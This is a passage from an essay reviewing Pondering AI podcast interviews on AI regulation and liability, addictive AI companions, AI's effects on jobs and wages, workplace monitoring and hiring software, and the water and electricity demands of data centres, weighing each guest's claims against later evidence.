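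The case supports Vogel's main point, since the judge treated old laws as applicable to new software. But the judge only refused to dismiss a claim and did not uphold it, and the case had already lasted more than three years. The case also conflicts with Vogel's statement to Nevala that "the user is the one who will be found liable". The defendant is Workday, the seller, and the applicants had sought jobs at other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Vogel had relied on federal guidance that employers can be liable for tools they buy, which does not rule out liability for sellers.

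She has since put her position more carefully. In Tech Brew's *This AI safety leader says it’s a mistake to think of AI as unregulated* (2025), she agreed that the United States has few rules written specifically for AI and said that cases under the older laws had "only started". I think she is right, and that the dispute with Kantayya is smaller than it sounds, because a law can cover a system for years before anyone finds out what it requires.

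Nevala's best question in the interview was whether transparency might become the new terms and conditions. A company would disclose that it uses AI, nobody would understand the disclosure, and the company would treat it as a "get out of jail free" card. In response, Vogel moved from liability to whether disclosure is useful. She wanted something like a nutrition label, updated as the system changes, with different versions for a school district and for a parent. She didn't mention a more reassuring implication of her own argument, that telling applicants about a discriminatory tool doesn't make it legal.

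Near the end, Nevala suggested to Vogel that regulation is there to inhibit harm, not innovation, a version of a slogan Nevala had used at a SAS conference that April. Vogel declined to endorse it. She said regulation is a tool that can be onerous or overbearing, though people often benefit from it.

### Hall on regulation

Hall had discussed some of these issues in a bonus episode, *Regulatory Progress & Pitfalls w/ Patrick Hall*, recorded during the week of the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023. He agreed with Vogel that a company should start with its existing duties on product liability, security, privacy and discrimination.

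They disagreed about how much those duties achieve. Hall said that companies have a business incentive to rush products out, that only "real regulation" would counter it, and that such regulation was "a decade away at minimum". He pointed out that President Biden's recent executive order on AI mostly bound government agencies and that NIST's risk framework was voluntary. Vogel called the order the most sweeping in history and thought people could take comfort from the government's work. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which supports Hall's view. Hall's timetable was too pessimistic for Europe, where the EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Colorado also passed a broad AI law in May of that year.

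Nevala also asked Hall whether talk of existential risk had taken over the term "AI safety". He called the idea "stupid" and said it was marketing, and that nuclear weapons and climate change would kill us long before AI did. But AI could pose an existential risk even if other dangers would kill us sooner and the warnings are good for business. Hall had been more open-minded about conscious machines. Nevala didn't challenge him. She restated his complaint more mildly, as a worry that distant dangers were drawing attention from present harms, and moved on to his forecast for 2024.

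### Mahari on AI companions

The laws Vogel listed mostly protect people from what others do to them, and are less help when a person is harmed by something he enjoys and keeps choosing. Robert Mahari, a researcher at Harvard Law School and the MIT Media Lab, discussed that problem in the April 2025 episode *Regulating Addictive AI with Robert Mahari*.

Mahari said that definitions of addiction vary but usually require repeated behaviour that has bad consequences. Repeated use is easy to imagine because an AI companion can produce endless material to suit one user, whereas social media can only show people what other people have made. The user also doesn't have to give anything in return. Friends sometimes need comforting, and Mahari fears that people who get used to only taking from a relationship will lose the skills that other relationships require.

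Mahari's evidence is weaker than his account of the danger. He and his colleague Pat Pataranutaporn had analysed a million ChatGPT conversation logs. In *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’* (2024), they report that sexual role-playing was the second most popular use. That shows demand, but not addiction or harm, and a fairly small number of heavy users could account for much of it. The essay also cites their research suggesting that people who want an AI to care about them write in ways that bring out caring replies. Mahari told Nevala that some people report spending more time with AI companions than they would like. He said nobody yet knew who was most vulnerable, though he suspected that loneliness mattered and that the danger was not confined to children.

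Mahari prefers "regulation by design", which means building the limit into the product, as when toys are made too big for a baby to swallow. The limit could also adapt to the user. Mahari compared this to a speed limit, which has to be fixed for human drivers but could change with the rain and traffic if cars drove themselves. An AI companion might be allowed to flirt more with a user who wanted that, as long as he showed no signs of isolation or addiction. The company would have to watch him closely to know this, and Mahari acknowledged that it could use the same data to exploit him.

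Nevala doubted that it could work at all. She called the science of reading people's feelings from their faces and words "smoke and mirrors" and said it was not far from the old belief that a face reveals character. Mahari first replied that he would rather assume that engineers will solve the technical problems. But her objection improved his answer more than any other question did in these interviews. He told her "you flipped this" and proposed something much simpler. A message could ask a user who had spent six hours on the platform whether everything was all right, or the platform could shut the user out the next day. The company would only have to count hours, so it would not need to monitor anyone's mood.

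The objection remains that adults should be free to choose. Mahari and Pataranutaporn ask in their essay, "Who are we to say that what you like is not what you deserve?" Mahari thinks this objection is harder to answer for chatbots than for smoking, because a smoker harms people nearby and costs the health service money, while someone who stays at home with a chatbot may burden nobody. He told Nevala that he didn't know how to get around this. His partial reply is that users may be unable to give meaningful consent to a system that has so much information about how to hold their attention. If that were enough to override an adult's choice, it would also justify restricting a good deal of advertising.

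The objection is much weaker against a reminder than against a lockout, since a reminder leaves the decision with the user. In the United States, the objection is also a legal one, because the First Amendment limits government regulation of speech. In a Hoover Institution discussion of addictive social media, three legal scholars considered whether the Constitution treats rules about design differently from rules about content. If it does, a limit on hours would be easier to defend in court than a limit on flirting.

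Mahari also suggested taxing engagement, because companies earn more the longer people stay, but he admitted that they might pass the cost on to the most dependent users.

New York and California have since passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's Senate Bill 243 took effect in January 2026 and requires companies to remind users every three hours to take a break, but only users they know are minors. Both laws also require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Brookings continued the debate in May 2026 with a webinar, *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue*.

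The reminders are similar to Mahari's pop-up message, and neither law bars adults from using AI companions. California's break reminder has the narrow focus he warned against, since it doesn't cover a lonely man of 40. New York's does, but it only reminds him that his companion is a machine, which he almost certainly knows already. After a few weeks, he may barely read it.

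## Work, wages and data centres: Simon Johnson and others

Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, appeared on Pondering AI in March 2024 to discuss how AI software bought by employers may affect jobs and pay. Seven months later, he shared the Nobel prize in economics with Daron Acemoglu, his co-author on the book *Power and Progress*, and James Robinson. They won it for research on how institutions affect economic development.

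### The productivity bandwagon

Johnson and Acemoglu coined the term "productivity bandwagon" for an idea they consider so common in economics that nobody had named it. According to this idea, better technology lets each worker produce more, so employers want more workers and raise wages to compete for them. Johnson thinks this happens sometimes, but not automatically.

The second step is the most likely to fail, as Johnson's example shows. Someone he knows runs a call centre in the United States where AI now transcribes the calls, and does it better than the staff did. This has cut the average call from seven minutes to six, so the centre needs six people where it needed seven. Johnson didn't expect the owner to fire anyone, only to hire fewer people as others left. He knew of other cases in which one person could do the work of ten.

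Output per employee in the call centre has risen by a sixth, but that is an average, and an employer deciding whether to hire needs to know what one more person would add. Six employees can now do the work of seven, so if customers call no more often than before, a seventh would have nothing to do. Calls would have to rise by a sixth to keep all seven busy. Where one person can do the work of ten, calls would have to rise tenfold to keep all ten busy.

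### Britain and the American car industry

Johnson's main example of failure is Britain. Manufacturers began to mechanise cotton in the 1780s, yet by his account most workers in the 1840s lived little better than workers had 60 years earlier. In the north of England, where he comes from, children still worked underground for 12 hours a day, pushing coal carts with their heads. Educated people argued that limits on hours or child labour would ruin the country's prosperity, and Johnson thinks people now make the same argument against rules for AI.

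That summer, he gave Nesterak a more precise account of who gained and who lost, in *A Conversation with Simon Johnson about Technology and Prosperity*. Skilled weavers did well when machines took over spinning, presumably because cheap yarn made their work more valuable, but they did badly when machines later took over weaving.

War and population growth also held wages down. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and its population roughly doubled in the first half of the 19th century. Johnson's example shows that productivity can rise for two generations while living standards stagnate, but not how much of the stagnation the machines caused.

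His example of success is the American car industry. The country made about 2,400 cars in 1900. In 1929, Ford and General Motors made 1.5 million each, and the industry employed about 400,000 people, mostly in good jobs. Each worker made far more cars than before, but sales grew even faster. Many of the new jobs required expertise, so companies paid well to keep the people who had it.

Johnson thinks the computer age has been closer to the British case. Since about 1980, Americans with degrees have earned more in real terms, while the earnings of men who didn't finish college have been flat or falling. The labour market split in two, which his MIT colleague David Autor calls polarisation, but there was no mass unemployment.

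### Three conditions

When Nevala asked what had made shared prosperity possible, Johnson named three things. Technology created new tasks that required skill. Trade unions pressed for a share of the gains, and some also insisted on training, as the dockworkers' union did in the 1950s and 1960s. Political reform weakened the hold of a few rich people on government. He said that AI might or might not create new skilled tasks, that American private-sector unions are weak, and that the political system is "a complete mess".

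His own examples suggest that the first condition matters most. The United Auto Workers, a union he praised for getting its members trained, was founded in 1935, six years after the boom year he cited. Unions had applied some pressure earlier, but hundreds of thousands of good jobs in car plants came before strong unions. Unions may better explain why those jobs stayed good than why they appeared.

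Johnson's proposals are modest compared with his diagnosis. He would offer public prizes for technology that makes workers more capable, as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA did for self-driving cars. He would limit surveillance at work, and he wants the government to hire more AI experts to improve its services and judge what companies tell it. He also suggested "data collectives" that would let people control who uses their data.

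His advice to unions is more original. He argues that a union that wins only higher wages gives managers another reason to buy machines, so it should also bargain over training and over which technology the company develops. The advice is sound, but it would do little for people in workplaces without a union, which he says make up most of the private sector. The prizes have a similar limitation, because an employer could use a prize-winning tool either to help its nurses or electricians do more or to employ fewer of them.

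He is clearer about who currently makes these choices. His example was the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Johnson said Altman used persuasion rather than coercion, convincing people that progress in AI required him to be in charge. Johnson told Edwards (2025), in *Tech’s Winner-Take-All Trap*, that he feared a "vision oligarchy", in which a few people decide what technology is for.

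### The case for wider gains

An economist who expects wider gains would argue that the call centre's savings help pay for jobs elsewhere. The company may cut its prices, leaving its customers with money to spend on something else, which somebody must be hired to provide. Or the owner may keep the savings as profit and then spend or invest them. Johnson himself told Nesterak that the number of horses used in British transport rose as the railways spread, because passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station.

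Susan Athey, a Stanford economist whom McDowell (2025) describes as cautiously optimistic, adds that "we're not going to have enough jobs" isn't a well-defined claim. She says people could do many valuable things for each other, and the real question is whether those who would receive the services can pay.

Johnson doesn't predict mass unemployment, though this is a good reply to anyone who does. A call centre worker who moves to a worse-paid job caring for the elderly is still employed, but also fits the polarisation he describes. The answer to Athey's question about who can pay depends on how widely people share the gains.

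Recent evidence is clearer about what AI can do than about what people earn. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest public model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The index tests professional projects, whereas Johnson had told Nesterak that the people most immediately at risk were in routine office jobs, between roughly the 20th and 30th percentiles of pay.

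The American economy as a whole has changed much less. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". That fits Johnson's 2024 forecast of no sudden acceleration. National figures cannot yet settle his dispute with the optimists, because they barely show the productivity gains that form the first step of the bandwagon, let alone its effect on wages.

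### Questions that already contain the answer

Early in the interview, Nevala asked Johnson whether AI differs fundamentally from earlier technology, since it replaces mental as well as physical work. He said no, because machines take over tasks with a routine element, and much of what educated people do turns out to be routine. He said he would like to think he had had three original thoughts that morning, but probably hadn't.

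This was her most useful question, because his whole argument from history depends on the answer. The obvious follow-up was whether AI could also learn the new tasks that people took up when earlier machines took over their old ones. If it can, and does them more cheaply, the first of his three conditions fails and the car industry is a poor guide. Johnson came close to this point later, when he suggested that using AI to help a call centre's least skilled staff might be an "interim step" towards replacing everyone there.

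Several of Nevala's other questions contained his thesis. She asked whether people fall into a trap of celebrating technology's benefits without acknowledging what it took to get them, and he told her, "I think you put that very well." When she asked whether society has to accept a painful transition, she added, "I believe your answer would be, no", and he answered, "Absolutely". When she asked whether companies and public institutions were failing to take active responsibility for displaced workers, he said that was a good way of framing it.

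When she agreed, she sometimes added to the argument. She pointed out that a company may not raise the pay of less skilled workers who can do skilled work with AI, and may instead use them to push down everyone else's pay. Johnson built on this in his remark about an interim step.

But Nevala mentioned the best argument against Johnson only to reject it. She said that because nobody today would choose to go back to the 1800s, people conclude that a rough transition is acceptable, and she called that attitude callous. British living standards did eventually rise far above those of the 1780s, so she could have asked Johnson whether earlier limits on machinery would have spared the weavers or mainly delayed the railways. To answer, he would have had to say which protections help workers without slowing the technology that later creates jobs for them. Limits on child labour might well do that,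 though a ban on power looms might not.

### Scherer on choosing tools and choosing people

Matthew Scherer is a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit in Washington. In the 2024 episode *Working with AI with Matthew Scherer*, he said that AI works best when workers adopt it because they find it useful. He uses the writing assistant Grammarly and rejects many of its suggestions.

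This would give workers some of the influence Johnson wants for them, without waiting for stronger unions. But it would protect their control over the work better than it would protect their jobs. If seven clerks each choose a tool that saves an hour a day, their employer may still notice that six could do the work.

Nevala raised the harder case of software that monitors workers for their own safety. Scherer accepts cameras that spot hazards on a warehouse floor, but objects when an employer cites safety as a reason to analyse every email or conversation. He said employers often seem to introduce monitoring around the time staff try to form a union. He thinks an employer should have a legitimate purpose for monitoring and collect only what that purpose requires.

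Scherer is most sceptical about software that chooses whom to hire. He said we are bad at measuring what makes a good employee, and that nobody can automate the search for something they can't measure. His example is basketball, where teams have far more data on candidates than most jobs offer. Before the professional draft, teams have years of statistics on players who have been doing almost exactly the same job, and they add interviews, workouts and physical tests. According to SAS's transcript, he said there are still "more misses than hits", because nobody can measure how a player will fit in with a team or keep improving.

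The example shows that predicting performance is hard, but not that software does it worse than people, since people make the draft picks. His standard is also strict, because he counts a pick as a miss unless the team gets the best player available. A team that found the best of 20 players a fifth of the time would miss four times out of five, yet it would succeed four times as often as it would by choosing at random.

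He has a better argument about scale. A bad program can reject far more applications than a bad recruiter could read, which matters for bias in hiring software as well as for simple error. He also said that such a system cannot recognise the value of an experience that is new to it. That is a fair criticism of software that counts keywords, but a current language model can read an unusual CV and suggest why it might be relevant. The difficulty he described remains, because the suggestion may not predict anything about the job.

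Scherer's example from his time as a prosecutor is more convincing than the basketball one. His office judged prosecutors by the trials they won and lost, which punished those who took the hardest cases. A program trained on that record would learn to prefer people with easy cases. He concluded that we may never be able to automate hiring for most jobs, and that this "should be OK".

### Monahan on the story employers tell

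Johnson and Scherer both describe employers who buy AI to save on staff. Kelly Monahan, who used to run the research institute at the freelance marketplace Upwork, wants those employers to describe the technology differently. The notes to her September 2026 episode, *Labored Narratives with Kelly Monahan*, list topics including how leaders "lose the plot", whether people are lazy, and the danger in humanising AI, which has long concerned Nevala.

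They also mention "AI as an elevator". Another podcast, AI-Curious, lists her "elevator to skyscraper" analogy for thinking about how AI should reshape work. Presumably, the point is that a lift saves people some stairs in an old building, but matters more because it lets architects design taller ones. Johnson's railway example similarly supports using technology to do new things, not just the old ones with fewer people.

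They differ on what would persuade an employer to do so. Monahan's approach relies on leaders changing their minds. Johnson told Nevala that he had met senior technology executives who were thoughtful and happy to discuss good jobs, but who ultimately put cutting labour costs first. If he is right, a better story will have little effect unless unions, laws or competitors change what is profitable.

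Monahan does give employers a self-interested reason to listen. In June 2025 the podcast Expert Intelligence introduced her with a finding from her research, that 77% of employees feel AI makes their work harder. A company that cuts staff to save money may therefore be left with slower workers. The employees were judging the tools they had at the time, which have since improved a great deal. Upwork also had an interest in the subject, since it makes money when companies hire freelancers.

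The Financial Times reporter Sarah O'Connor raises a similar doubt in her book *We Are Not Machines*. According to Flanagan's *What are we building?* (2026), O'Connor once believed that technology would automate dull and dangerous work, but now disputes the claim that AI will free people for more creative tasks and more leisure.

### Allgood on water

Masheika Allgood looks at the burdens AI places on people who may never use it at work. She trained as a lawyer, later worked at the chipmaker NVIDIA and now runs AllAI Consulting. In the December 2025 episode *An Environmental Grounding with Masheika Allgood*, she told Nevala that she sees no benefit in generative AI but some in older kinds of automation.

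Allgood most wanted to "kill dead" the belief that data centres with closed-loop cooling use hardly any water. Such a system recirculates the liquid that cools the computers, but Allgood pointed out that the heat still has to go somewhere. In the arrangement she described, a second circuit takes the heat to the roof, where water evaporates and carries it into the air, so this circuit constantly needs more water.

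She is right that "closed loop" can mislead, but wrong to say that every such system works this way. A car radiator is also a closed loop, and it gets rid of heat by passing air over metal. Data centres can do the same, though this usually takes more electricity in hot weather. A town council should therefore ask how the building gets rid of its heat, and how much water that takes on the hottest day.

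Her main figures come from Google's environmental report. According to SAS's transcript, she said the company withdrew 10 billion gallons of water worldwide in a year and consumed 8 billion, mostly through evaporation. That consumption averages about 22 million gallons a day.

The same total helps check her claim that a single chatbot query uses more than the "8 ounces of water" people sometimes quote, because the water used in training should be added. Eight ounces is a sixteenth of a gallon, so a billion queries a day would use 62.5 million gallons, nearly three times Google's daily consumption for all its operations. The comparison is rough because Google's total excludes the water used by power stations, but eight ounces looks far too high for a typical query.

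The comparison Nevala herself cited, that a query uses as much energy as ten seconds of microwaving, was also too high. A reporter on Science Friday put the figure at about one second and said OpenAI's estimate of 0.34 watt-hours was in the same range. The reporter said the total may still be large because people send billions of queries.

Allgood thinks that figures per query miss the point anyway, because nobody can use a chatbot without the data centres behind it, and every use helps companies argue for building more. This is a better argument than her appeal to "sunk cost", a term economists use to mean the opposite of what she wants. Water already used in training is gone whether or not anyone sends another query, but a user can slightly influence whether a company trains and builds again.

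### Who pays for the electricity

Allgood's argument about electricity is stronger. Suppose a town needs 80 megawatts at its peak and a data centre asks for another 200. The utility has to upgrade the grid before the data centre opens, so it charges its existing customers in the meantime. If the company cancels the project, or closes the site after ten years, those customers keep paying for equipment they never needed.

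Nevala asked whether a more reliable grid might make up for this. Allgood conceded that residents would get something, but she compared the deal to paying $100 for a stick of gum, since a town that might have wanted 20 extra megawatts would be helping to pay for 200.

The outcome depends on the contract, however. Allgood said she knew of no state that required data centres to commit to a payment, but in July 2025, five months before the episode, Ohio's utilities commission had ordered new large data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they said they would need, even if they used less, for up to 12 years. They must also pay an exit fee if they cancel. Household bills could still rise, but the order moves much of the risk she described from residents to the data centres.

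In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Andy Masley rejects Allgood's wider case, arguing that data centres don't use especially large amounts of resources. For electricity, this is hard to reconcile with an estimate on the University of Chicago's podcast Big Brains that they could use up to 9% of the power generated in the United States by 2030. For water, he and Allgood, who says that water is "always local", could both be right, because an industry can use a small share of a country's water but a large share of one town's.

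She therefore focuses her advice on local government. Councils decide on zoning and water permits, sometimes after officials have signed non-disclosure agreements about the project. Council members usually know no more about data centres than other residents do. Allgood wrote a list of questions for residents to ask their councils, such as what would happen if every data centre left the grid at once. A high school student in Texas took a printout to his city council, which agreed to consider the questions.

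In November 2026, residents in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents elsewhere cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

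Measures usually reach the ballot where people are already worried, so these places were not a random sample. A vote also cannot establish how much water a data centre uses. But it gives residents a way to apply the kind of political pressure that Johnson said workers need, though that pressure may have little effect beyond the town. In *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), the hosts of MAIHT3k, a podcast critical of the industry, complained that leading Democrats had responded to the results by seeking closer ties with technology companies.
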